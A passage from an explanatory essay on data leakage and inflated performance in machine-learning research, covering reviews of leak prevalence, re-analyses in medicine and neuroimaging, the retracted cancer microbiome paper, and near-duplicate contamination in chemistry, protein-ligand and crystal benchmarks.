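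Some reviews from 2026 fit that prediction. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* screened 95 papers that used recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It found leaks from how the data were split in 41 papers and from feature selection in 34. Fourteen papers had both, so at least 61 of the 95 had a leak. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of research on tears in the body's main artery, found that 25 of 40 studies had selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data.

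But Kapoor and Narayanan's survey included only reviews that had found errors. It leaves out fields whose reviewers found none, so it is a poor guide to fields that nobody has checked. At least one recent review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, also from 2026, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. It relied on what each paper reported, which would not have revealed the civil-war errors, so some of the 85 may well have leaks. Still, the 55% in the online table is a rate for fields where reviewers looked for errors and found some, and a lower bound on the number of affected papers places almost no limit on the rate across all of ML-based science.

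Reviewers can also reach very different counts in the same literature. Singh and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of models that detect bleeding in images from a swallowed camera. Of the studies they assessed, they rated only 2.9% at high risk of bias for internal validation. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 review of 15 such studies, added further criteria and rated only two at low risk for validation. Singh and colleagues had included 12 of those 15 studies.

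Counting affected papers is different from counting false conclusions, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, counts as one affected paper, but the re-analysis dealt only with its civil war results, and its results about the court may still be sound.

Some of the errors that reviewers count barely change a score. The aortic-dissection review raises a concern about 25 studies that rescaled their data without stating that they based the rescaling only on the training set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a comparison across 2,047 datasets, found that rescaling based on all the data made practically no difference. Selecting features using all the data can change a score a great deal when there are many features and few patients, but a simple count weights both errors equally.

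A few reviewers have tried to estimate how much leakage inflates scores by comparing papers with and without leaks. In the schizophrenia review, the median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with a leak and 86% for those without. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found an average accuracy of 95.5% in 14 papers with high leakage and 80.2% in five with low leakage. Based on this difference, the review suggests that leakage inflates accuracy by 6% to 24%.

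Leakage probably doesn't explain all of these gaps. Researchers who split their data carefully may also choose harder tasks or include more varied patients, and either would lower their scores. Five papers are also very few for an average. Repeating one analysis with and without the leak avoids both problems, but it requires the code and data, and few reviewers do it.

In a 2024 essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the figure of about 650 papers a "vast underestimate". Most of the 30 fields are medical, and they strongly suspect that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work, since errors there can do more harm. If so, a field may be missing from the table only because nobody has checked its papers. That is a good reason to believe that many more than 650 papers are affected, but it doesn't make the rate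 any more certain.

Their practical advice can be justified with less evidence than the word "crisis" can. They expect such failures until good practice is better established, and they ask journal editors and policymakers to treat results from ML-based science as tentative. The same few errors have turned up in 30 fields, and careful critics missed one of them in a prominent paper. This is enough reason to check a result before relying on it, whatever the overall rate turns out to be.

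### Why researchers trust a good result

Kapoor and Narayanan think hype is the biggest reason this research is poor, because it has left researchers less skeptical than they should be. Researchers who expect a model to do well assume a poor score means they did something wrong, so they keep adjusting the model, even though the outcome may be hard to predict. They tend to accept a good score, although they should suspect a leak. If the score is even better than they expected, they may conclude the model has found patterns no human could have thought of.

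This habit would inflate published scores even if mistakes were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, because researchers would find and correct only the mistakes that lowered their scores.

Kapoor and Narayanan use the example of civil-war prediction, which first interested them in leakage. The papers reported AUCs well above 0.9 for predicting the outbreak of war, which Kapoor and Narayanan think should have looked impossible. The errors tend to persist because peer reviewers rarely examine code and journals almost never retract faulty papers. After a failed attempt to replicate a paper, only 3% of the articles that cite the paper also cite the attempt.

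Inflated scores can also keep correct work from being published. Frustrated researchers have told Kapoor and Narayanan privately that they cannot publish such work because their models do not beat the inflated scores in the literature.

*People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, in American Scientist, disputes that machine learning is to blame for replication problems. It draws a comparison with early studies in Iowa that seemed to show that preschool raised children's IQ. By 1940, critics had shown that statistical artifacts, including the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move toward the average on a second test, could explain the results. Nobody concluded that statistics was causing a crisis in science, and the article argues that no method of analysis is reliable without proper controls.

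This objection is about causes and is compatible with every number in the survey. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with much of it. They trace the problem partly to pressures that affect all of science, such as the need to publish often and the preference for positive results. They argue that machine learning makes the problem worse because its code is more complex and less standardized than that of traditional statistics, and because ready-made tools let people build models without knowing the pitfalls.

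Their explanation of why researchers trust good scores rests on their observations and correspondence. They have not measured how often researchers double-check high scores compared with low ones. The civil-war papers fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one in which researchers are equally careful with every score, journals prefer striking results, and leakage easily produces them.

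## Cases in medicine and biology

Near-perfect scores sometimes make other researchers suspicious enough to redo an analysis from scratch. In medicine and biology, some of these re-analyses are detailed enough to separate the effect of leakage from the effects of other flaws.

### Preterm birth and synthetic patients

Since 2008, researchers have had free access to 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Each recording was made with electrodes on the woman's abdomen and lasts about 30 minutes. A model might be able to use such recordings to warn doctors of a birth before 37 weeks. Only 38 of the 300 pregnancies ended that early.

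Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 studies that had used machine learning on these recordings. Many reported near-perfect predictions, although preterm birth is still hard to predict in practice. Vandewiele and colleagues considered only three of the 24 sound, and those three had modest results. One was 89% accurate on a subset of recordings where always predicting a term birth would have been 86% accurate.

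Of the other 21 studies, eight had tested their models on a reduced set of recordings without justifying it. That makes the results unstable and unrepresentative, but it is not a leak, because it gives the model no information about the test patients. Two had cut the recordings into segments and may have put segments of one recording in both the training and test sets. The remaining 11 had apparently oversampled before splitting the data, and Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11.

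Ten of the 11 used SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) or a close relative of it. SMOTE doesn't copy the rare cases. It creates new ones that lie between them, and the leak arises as follows:

1. SMOTE takes a real preterm patient, A, and finds the preterm patients most similar to her.
2. It picks one of them, B, and places a synthetic patient at a random point on the line between the two. If A has the values 0.30 and 0.60 on two measurements and B has 0.40 and 0.80, the midpoint is a synthetic patient with 0.35 and 0.70, labeled "preterm".
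3. It repeats this until both groups are the same size. With 262 births at term and 38 preterm, that takes 224 synthetic patients, so each real preterm patient helps to produce about 12 of them.
4. Only then does the researcher split the data, say into ten parts for cross-validation. When A is in the test part, about 90% of the synthetic patients made from her are in the training set, with the right answer attached.

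The model can therefore recognize A from her near-copies. The test set is also unrealistic, because 224 of the 262 preterm cases in the enlarged dataset are synthetic, and so are about 85% of those in the test set. Splitting the data before applying SMOTE prevents both problems, since SMOTE then uses only training patients and the test set contains only real patients.

To show how large the effect can be, Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with five random measurements each and labeled a random 10% of them positive. Oversampling with SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets gave an AUC of 0.95. Oversampling after the split gave 0.48, and not oversampling gave 0.49.

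They then rebuilt the 11 studies from their published descriptions, choosing favorable settings where details were missing. Oversampling before splitting the data reproduced every published score to within five points, but oversampling after the split gave AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62. Seven of the studies had reported AUCs, all at least 0.88, and the highest fell from 0.994 to 0.624.

This evidence is indirect, because the error is inferred from scores that only the error reproduces. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) supports the inference with arithmetic. Only certain combinations of scores are possible for a known number of patients, and the published scores it examined could not have come from five-fold cross-validation on the original recordings, however the researchers divided them.

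The recordings may still contain a weak signal. The best of several thousand features had an AUC of 0.69 on its own, though that is probably too high because Vandewiele and colleagues chose and scored the feature on the same recordings. They did not call for retractions and wrote that they did not want to single out any study. When a reviewer remarked that the errors were quite obvious, they replied that this was the reason to write about them, since so many studies with these errors had passed peer review.

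### The same error in a heart-disease study

Six years later, the same error was still causing disputes. In 2024, Iacobescu and colleagues reported that a nearest-neighbor model could identify heart disease with 99% accuracy in a US health survey of 306,939 people, about 8% of whom had the disease. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, noticed that the paper described balancing the two groups before splitting the data. They rebuilt the analysis both ways and got these accuracies:

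| Model | Published | Rebuilt, balanced before the split | Rebuilt, balanced after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The nearest-neighbor model lost 22 points. Seven remain unexplained, because the rebuilt analysis did not reach 0.99 even with the error. The other 15 cannot all be attributed to near-copies of test patients, because the balancing method, SMOTE-ENN, also deletes records whose nearest neighbors belong to the other group. If researchers use it before the split, it removes difficult cases from the test set and raises the share of ill people there far above 8%. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task even without a leak, since a rule that always predicts "healthy" would be right about 92% of the time in the original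 survey population, more often than any of the corrected models.

In *Reply to Eltawil et al*, Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues (2026) conceded that the near-perfect result was an artifact and should not stand. They published new figures from an analysis that split the data first. In that analysis, the nearest-neighbor model had an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.714, and only one in five of the people it flagged had heart disease.

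They rejected some other criticisms. Eltawil and colleagues had found it suspicious that the model compared each person with only two neighbors, but the corrected model did the same and its score was unremarkable. They also maintained that the comparison between model types still holds. This is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbor model, which had the highest accuracy in the original paper but has the lowest AUC of the six models in the corrected table.

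### Microbial DNA in tumors

Sequencing a tumor produces many short stretches of DNA, called reads, and nearly all of them are human. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), published in Nature, Poore and colleagues looked for microbes among the remaining reads in more than 17,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection covering 33 types of cancer. They reported that most cancer types had their own microbial signature, in the tumor and in the blood, and that most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate. The findings suggested that a blood test for cancer might be possible, and they were important in the founding of a company, Micronoma.

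Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because the models relied on organisms that made no sense in human disease, including some known only from the ocean or extreme environments. They downloaded the data and found two separate errors, only the second of which is leakage: most of the reads counted as microbial were probably human, and a later processing step had marked samples with their cancer type.

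Poore and colleagues had discarded reads that matched a reference copy of the human genome, but more than a million human reads remained in the average sample. They then compared the remaining reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes. Some draft bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA mislabeled as bacterial, and the database did not include the human genome, which would have given the human reads a better match. Human reads were therefore counted as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues counted 560,000 reads of the bacterium *Streptococcus* on average, while Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

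They tested this explanation on one bladder tumor. When they searched its unmatched reads against a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, they got about 1.4 million matches. After they added the human genome to the database, about 11,000 were left.

Miscounting human reads as microbial does not by itself enable a model to distinguish between cancers. If the human DNA that the filter misses differs between cancers, a model based on the miscounted reads might correctly predict the cancer type of new samples, but its success would not be evidence about microbes.

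The marking happened during normalization, which was meant to remove differences between the laboratories that had sequenced the samples. Before this step, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. Afterward, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. In one version of the analysis, this virus was the most important input for recognizing that cancer.

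Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so no model could learn anything from the counts. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values and ran the original code on 12,803 tumors. The models recognized a typical cancer type with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90%, and for 14 of the 32 cancer types they did at least as well as the published models. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that normalization had added information about cancer type to the data, although they could not say exactly how.

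### The defense and the retraction

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defended the original conclusions. They pointed out that the normalization procedure had not used the cancer-type labels. They also found that models trained separately on each laboratory's samples predicted cancer type about equally well from normalized and unnormalized counts. This is good evidence that normalization did not create the whole signal. But the unnormalized counts still contained the misread human DNA, so the comparison cannot show that the signal came from microbes.

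On the miscounting, the original researchers found human DNA in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes they checked, about 1%. Removing every genus with an affected genome made little difference to the models. They attributed the critics' lower counts to a more complete human reference genome, which did not exist when the original paper came out. That partly excuses them, but it also implies that many of the reads they had counted as microbial were human. In later work, they had already used a better filter, which reduced the microbial share of all reads from 2.5% to 0.08%.

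The best part of the defense is a new analysis in which Sepich-Poore and colleagues applied the critics' method to 15,512 samples and still found microbial differences between cancer types. A weaker version of the claim could therefore be true, even though the original data do not support it.

Two members of that group, Austin and Korem, later disputed whether the shrimp virus proves leakage. In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025), they argue that zeros can acquire disease-related values without any leak. In their counterexample, a common transformation divides each count by the geometric mean (a kind of average) of its sample's counts and takes the logarithm. If zeros are first replaced by 1, a former zero becomes log(1/10), or −2.3, in a sample with a geometric mean of 10, and −4.6 in one with a geometric mean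 of 100. If one cancer's samples generally have higher counts, the former zeros will identify that cancer, even though the transformation processes each sample separately and uses no labels.

The argument shows that suspicious values alone don't prove leakage. It does not establish that the normalization in the Nature paper worked this way, since Austin and Korem say only that the two methods are similar. Nor does it make the shrimp virus a valid sign of cancer, because its value would reflect only the other counts in the sample. Aaron Thomason, a reader, suggested a different cause in a comment under Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). He wrote that the published file contained 58 genomes, including *Hepandensovirus*, that the original code had marked for removal before normalization. If he is right, the cause may have been a coding error.

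Nature's editors retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. The notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, states that expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. It does not specify which error was decisive. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the research, called the retraction warranted but still considered the major conclusions true.

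More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a paper on predicting cancer survival and drug response because they could not reproduce their results after reprocessing the data (*Retraction Note*). Another journal published *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) about an adrenal cancer study whose authors had agreed to redo their analysis. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later extended the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. These recounts do not provide corrected accuracy figures for the original models, so it is unclear how much of the reported accuracy came from leakage.

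### Deliberate leaks in brain-scan data

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, added errors on purpose, which let them test more than the errors a published paper happens to contain. They used brain scans from four studies of children and young people, the largest with nearly 8,000 participants. For each pair among 268 brain regions, they measured how closely activity rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connections per person. From these connections, they predicted each person's age, attention problems, and score on a test of reasoning with visual patterns.

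They measured success mainly by the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. In a dataset of roughly 400 to 600 people, each error changed the correlation as follows:

| Analysis | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Selecting connections on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
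| Duplicating 20% of participants | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives in both training and test sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Adjusting for scanning site on all the data | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Adjusting for other personal variables on all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Selecting connections on all the data and duplicating participants were the only errors that inflated the results substantially, and the other three datasets showed the same pattern. Both errors inflated results most where the scans held the least predictive information. The scans contained practically no usable information about attention problems, but selecting connections on all the data produced a correlation of 0.48, which would look like a real finding. Age was easy to predict without the error, so the error made little difference. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a 2017 paper on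 predicting suicidal thoughts in young people that had this error. A re-analysis without it found no predictive power. The paper had been cited 254 times and has since been retracted.

The adjustment for other personal variables made the predictions look worse than they were, so leakage can hide real relationships as well as produce false ones.

Relatives had little effect partly because most participants had none in the data. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only 563 pairs of twins, splitting twins between the training and test sets raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes. The effect for scanning site was near zero in these data, but Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that it would probably be large if one site had scanned all the patients and another all the healthy people.

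Sample size affected both the amount of inflation and how predictable it was. Selecting connections on all the data inflated results least in the largest dataset, because with thousands of people the same connections are selected whichever participants are left out. Rosenblatt and colleagues also drew smaller samples from each dataset. Putting relatives in both the training and test data changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25 with 100 people, and by between −0.12 and +0.13 with 400. An error that has little effect on average can therefore badly distort a single small study. Repeating the cross-validation with different random splits and taking the median reduced most of these swings, but not the inflation from selecting connections on all the data or duplicating people.

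All of these results come from fairly simple models. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable.

### Splitting by record or by patient

Researchers rarely duplicate 20% of their participants by accident, but many have several scans or images from each patient, and some still split the data by record instead of by patient. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a prominent preprint on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that contained this error. A reader noticed it, and the team quickly corrected it in the next version.

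*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (October 2026) measured the effect of leakage on models that classify brain tumors in MRI images. It compared a split that allowed duplicate images and shared patients across the training and test sets with one that did not. Accuracy was roughly 3 to 8 percentage points lower with the stricter split. In the main comparison, accuracy fell by 3.9 to 9.6 points on images with a detected copy in the training data, and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on images that shared only a patient with it. On images with neither connection, accuracy did not fall on average, which is strong evidence that the overlap caused the drop.

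An earlier version of the same study estimated the inflation at less than half a point. It missed some of the duplicates and compared affected with unaffected images within one test set. The two groups also came from different sources, and accuracy depended strongly on the source. Comparing different images can therefore hide a leak that is obvious when the same images are tested under both splits.

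Splitting data by patient does not prevent leakage through target encoding. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a paper on software for finding leaks, simulated 40 people with three records each and split the data correctly by patient. The AUC was 0.54, but adding a column with each person's average outcome raised it to 0.92. Only two of the 44 studies reviewed in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* met all three of the reviewers' criteria for credible results.

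Leakage in individual studies can also affect the meta-analyses that pool them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Long and colleagues concluded that brain scans predict the outcome of depression treatment better than clinical information does. van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, objected that the pooled results included studies with leakage. Pooling reduces random error, but it does not remove an upward bias that many of the studies share.

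### An autism model with several faults

Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, examined the code behind an autism classification result. The analysis combined brain scans with two screening questionnaires, and its reported balanced accuracy was 0.999. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on people with autism and the accuracy on people without it. After all the corrections, the balanced accuracy fell to 0.632.

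Removing the questionnaires lowered balanced accuracy to 0.637, which accounts for 0.362 of the total loss of 0.367. Each questionnaire had ten items, and the label the model had to predict was whether the total reached a threshold of four for toddlers or seven for adults. This rule reproduced the label in all 1,758 records.

Ubaida and colleagues include this fault in a broad definition of leakage, but they also call it a flaw in the task's design, which is a better description. Anyone using the model would have all ten answers at the time of the prediction, so the model receives nothing it should not have. The prediction is pointless because adding up the answers gives the label.

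The code had other faults that were clearly leakage. Some of its supposed model outputs were random numbers generated from the true diagnoses, and it chose between versions of the model by their results on the test site. Correcting both faults lowered balanced accuracy by another 0.080, to 0.557. Balanced accuracy then rose to 0.646, mainly because Ubaida and colleagues switched to a better-performing system when they corrected how the analysis combined its predictions. This gain offsets most of the loss from leakage in the overall figures. The loss attributed to each fault could also depend on the order in which the faults were corrected.

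The last correction, which was to stop using the test site's scans when adjusting for differences between sites, lowered the AUC by 0.013. In a separate comparison, using those scans raised the AUC by 0.024 for the combined system and by 0.031 for a random forest, with no clear effect on the other models. Rosenblatt and colleagues had found almost no effect from a similar error, but they did not hold out whole sites. A model should not have access to the test site's scans if the claim is that it works on new scanners. These gains may be overestimated, since the stricter analysis did not adjust the test site's scans at all.

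## Near-duplicates in chemistry and materials

Molecules, proteins and crystals come in families of similar items. After a random split, a model can score well by giving each test item roughly the value of its nearest relative in the training set. Researchers can use patient IDs to keep one patient's medical scans on the same side of a split, but molecules, proteins and crystals have no such family label, so researchers have to decide how similar two items must be to count as related.

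### How similar is too similar

Molecules come in families because a chemist who finds a promising compound makes many variants with the same core and different attachments, and tests them on the same protein. Blevins and Quigley, in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a model to tell from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 authors had published it. The right author was among the model's top five guesses 60% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A second model, given only these author probabilities and the name of the target protein, could still predict activity to some degree.

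Chemists usually compare two molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of the small fragments each molecule contains. The molecules' Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 45, and they share 35, the similarity is 35/50, or 0.70. Scores range from 0 for molecules with no fragments in common to 1 for molecules with the same fingerprint.

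Whether two molecules with a similarity of 0.70 count as near-duplicates depends on the threshold. *Mol-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a model for predicting molecular properties, clusters molecules at a threshold of 0.65 and puts each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, which would probably keep the pair together. A check for fingerprint similarities above 0.9 would not flag them. But the clustering method compares each molecule with the one at the center of its cluster, so two molecules at the edges of neighboring clusters can have a similarity above 0.65 and still end up on opposite sides of the split.

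The right limit on similarity between training and test compounds depends on the claim. A chemist who wants to rank new variants of a known drug will already have measurements of similar compounds, so the training set can legitimately include them. If the claim is that the model can find new kinds of drugs, including them is leakage. Blind prediction contests avoid exact copies by using unpublished compounds, but those compounds can still be similar to published ones.

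A popular compromise is the scaffold split, which puts molecules with the same ring framework in the same subset. Frameworks that differ by a single atom count as different, so closely related molecules can still be divided between the training and test sets. A blog post from Valence Labs reports that in a scaffold split of a well-known HIV dataset, 56% of the test molecules had very similar counterparts in the training set.

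Removing only exact copies does even less to prevent leakage. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments, warns that a test set without exact copies can still contain molecules similar to many in the training data. Leaks can also come from a helper program, such as one that predicts chemical formulas, if its training data included the test molecules. The audit found evaluation problems in at least 17 of 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year, though some were coding errors and not leaks.

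Some test sets contain exact copies of molecules in the training data. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) checked the overlap between ChEMBL, a large database of measured drug activity, and DUD-E, a test in which a model must pick out a protein's known binders from among decoys. Across ten proteins, the share of binders already in ChEMBL ranged from 1.2% to 99.1% and averaged 50%. The average for decoys was 0.08%. On the worst-affected proteins, a model trained on ChEMBL could therefore do very well by picking out the molecules it had seen before.

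### Binding strength

PDBbind is a database of three-dimensional structures of proteins bound to small molecules, called ligands. Each structure comes with a measurement of how strongly the two bind, which drug designers want models to predict. The standard test for these models is CASF-2016, a set of 285 protein-ligand complexes from PDBbind itself.

Researchers had suspected for years that this test was too easy. *GRIPHIN*, a 2026 paper on another such model, reports that scores dropped when Francoeur and colleagues kept similar complexes in the same cross-validation fold. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) described PDBBind's standard subsets as cross-contaminated with similar proteins and ligands, and proposed a new split.

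Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every test complex with every training complex by the shape of the protein, the fingerprint of the ligand, and the ligand's position in the protein's pocket. They used shape because two proteins with quite different sequences can fold into nearly the same structure. By their thresholds, 49% of the test complexes had a close match in the training data. They had to remove only 4% of the training complexes to separate the two sets. They also removed another 7.8% that closely resembled other training complexes, and called the remaining training set CleanSplit.

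Graber and colleagues tested how well recall alone could predict binding strength, using a lookup rule that averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes. With the original training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published neural networks. A version that compared only the ligands reached 0.707. With CleanSplit, the correlations fell to 0.653 and 0.625.

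Graber and colleagues call this drop dramatic, but a correlation of 0.65 is still high for a rule that uses no chemistry. Their filter may also exaggerate the drop. It removes a similar training complex only if its binding strength is similar too, because the researchers wanted to keep the informative cases in which a small structural change has a large effect. The similar complexes that remain have different binding strengths, so a lookup rule that relies on them predicts poorly.

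Graber and colleagues then tried to retrain the best published models on CleanSplit. For most, the code, training instructions or data were unavailable, and they managed to retrain only two. One was Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018. When trained on a recent version of PDBbind, it had a typical error of 1.046 on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten in binding strength, the lowest error of any model tested on all 285 complexes. When trained on CleanSplit, it did little better than the lookup rules. The performance of the other model, GenScore, fell much less.

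This is strong evidence that Pafnucy's record score came mostly from similar complexes in the training data. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that leakage largely drives the performance of existing models, since one of the two models tested held up fairly well. Graber and colleagues' own model, GEMS, kept a high score when trained on CleanSplit. It failed when they removed the protein from its input, which would not have happened if it relied only on remembering ligands.

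### How a ligand sits in a protein

Co-folding programs predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Developers often test these programs on structures released after the training data ends. This excludes exact copies if the dates are right, but the test set can still contain near-duplicates because laboratories keep publishing new structures of the same popular proteins with slightly different ligands.

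Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much near-duplicates matter. It contains 2,600 high-quality structures released after September 30, 2021, the training cutoff of the four programs they tested: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each one, they searched the older data for the most similar structure.

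The similarity score multiplies the fraction of the protein's pocket that the two structures share by how well their ligands overlap in space. If 90% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 80%, the score is 72 out of 100. If only 30% of the pocket matches, the same ligand overlap gives a score of 24. A high score therefore requires similar ligands in similar positions within similar pockets.

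A prediction counted as a success if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position and got the ligand's contacts with the protein right. For all four programs, the success rate rose with similarity to the training data. Some proteins are heavily overrepresented, and the largest cluster held 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme. The trend was the same, however, when Škrinjar and colleagues counted one structure per cluster.

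Škrinjar and colleagues also explain why earlier tests missed the problem. The validation of AlphaFold 3 treated proteins as different if less than 40% of their sequences matched, and ligands as different if their fingerprint similarity was below 0.85. The team found pairs below one of these thresholds whose ligands bind in almost the same way. The programs usually found the right pocket even when similarity was low. Their errors were in predicting how an unfamiliar ligand fits into it.

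Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs largely memorize. A correlation between similarity and success does not prove this on its own, because unusual complexes might be harder to predict. Their comparison with Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 with almost two more years of training data, makes memorization the better explanation. The extra data, more than 25,000 database entries, meant that more of the test structures had a close match in the training data, but it did not seem to improve predictions for those that still had none. A model can therefore get a better overall score from more data without getting better at unfamiliar cases.

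Programs did better at low similarity when the ligand was a common one, such as a cofactor that many proteins use. Škrinjar and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem comes partly from a lack of data, since most drug-like molecules appear in few structures.

A prospective test on a single protein gave more favorable results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) compared predictions with 489 clearly resolved structures of the protein Mac1. Three co-folding programs put the ligand in the right area in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with 80% for DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program. The paper reports that co-folding can accurately reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in the training data. However, the percentages count any prediction that puts the ligand's center within 2.5 ångströms of the true one, which is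 a loose criterion. Runs N' Poses also found that locating the pocket was rarely the problem. Both results can be right if new ligands are manageable in some well-studied proteins and difficult in most others.

Lookup rules are also a useful baseline for binding predictions. *Issue #048* of Mahale's newsletter (2026) describes BALLROOM, a pair of benchmarks by Gutermuth and colleagues. A program has to say which of two ligands binds the same pocket more strongly, when the measured difference is at least tenfold. Boltz-2 did better than the conventional docking programs, none of which clearly beat a rule based on the molecules' weight. But a nearest-neighbor model trained on the same public measurements did better than Boltz-2. Boltz-2's score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that it can do more than recall similar molecules.

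### An audit of 51 benchmark configurations

The examples so far are datasets that someone already had reason to suspect. Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026), in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, applied one set of criteria to 51 configurations from widely used collections. These represent fewer than 51 separate datasets because some are the same data split in different ways. Two of the drug–protein datasets appear four times each.

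The training and test data shared molecules in the vast majority of the configurations, but the overlap was mostly small. The highest reported rate after adjusting for dataset size was 4.95%, in a dataset on how quickly liver cells break down drugs. In the datasets that pair drugs with proteins, the same drug or the same protein often appeared in both the training and test data, but the same pair almost never did, with a maximum of 0.174%.

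For 28 datasets of molecular properties, Schuh and colleagues sorted every test molecule by its relation to the training data:

| Test molecules | Share |
|---|---|
| No problem found | 59.2% |
| Same ring framework as a training molecule | 31.5% |
| Close relative of a training molecule | 7.1% |
| Exact copy of a training molecule | 1.3% |
| Duplicate or conflicting measurements | 0.9% |

Schuh and colleagues count only the last two groups as contamination, because predicting a relative's value can be a legitimate task. By the formula for memorized duplicates, a 1.3% share of exact copies would inflate an accuracy of 80% by about a quarter of a percentage point. Exact copies are a minor problem in these datasets on average, even though nearly all configurations have some.

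In the audit, Schuh and colleagues also tested whether the best model on each dataset ranked first because of these flaws. They kept all the predictions fixed and rescored them on only the problem-free molecules, and the original leader stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets. They then scored the models on test sets in which 75% of the molecules were exact copies or close relatives of training molecules. In 20 of the 28 datasets, the original leader had less than a 50% chance of coming first on these test sets. Rankings were also unstable on random test sets of the same size, so some of this effect is due to chance.

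Another obstacle is that a dataset can change after a score is published. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (2026) examined the top-ranked models on the leaderboards of Therapeutics Data Commons, one of the collections in Schuh and colleagues' audit. It could not exactly reproduce the results of even perfectly described models, and attributes this to the lack of fixed, numbered versions of the data. Without them, nobody can be certain which molecules a model was tested on.

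### Crystals, disorder and the A-Lab

Crystals are harder to compare than molecules. A crystal is a repeating pattern of atoms, and it is described by one repeating unit, called the unit cell, and the positions of the atoms in it. Many different unit cells can describe the same crystal, so duplicates are easy to miss. The 2025 paper *All That Structure Matches Does Not Glitter* found that only about 40% of the structures in carbon-24, a widely used dataset of carbon crystals, were unique. Splitting such data at random puts copies of the same crystal in both the training and test sets.

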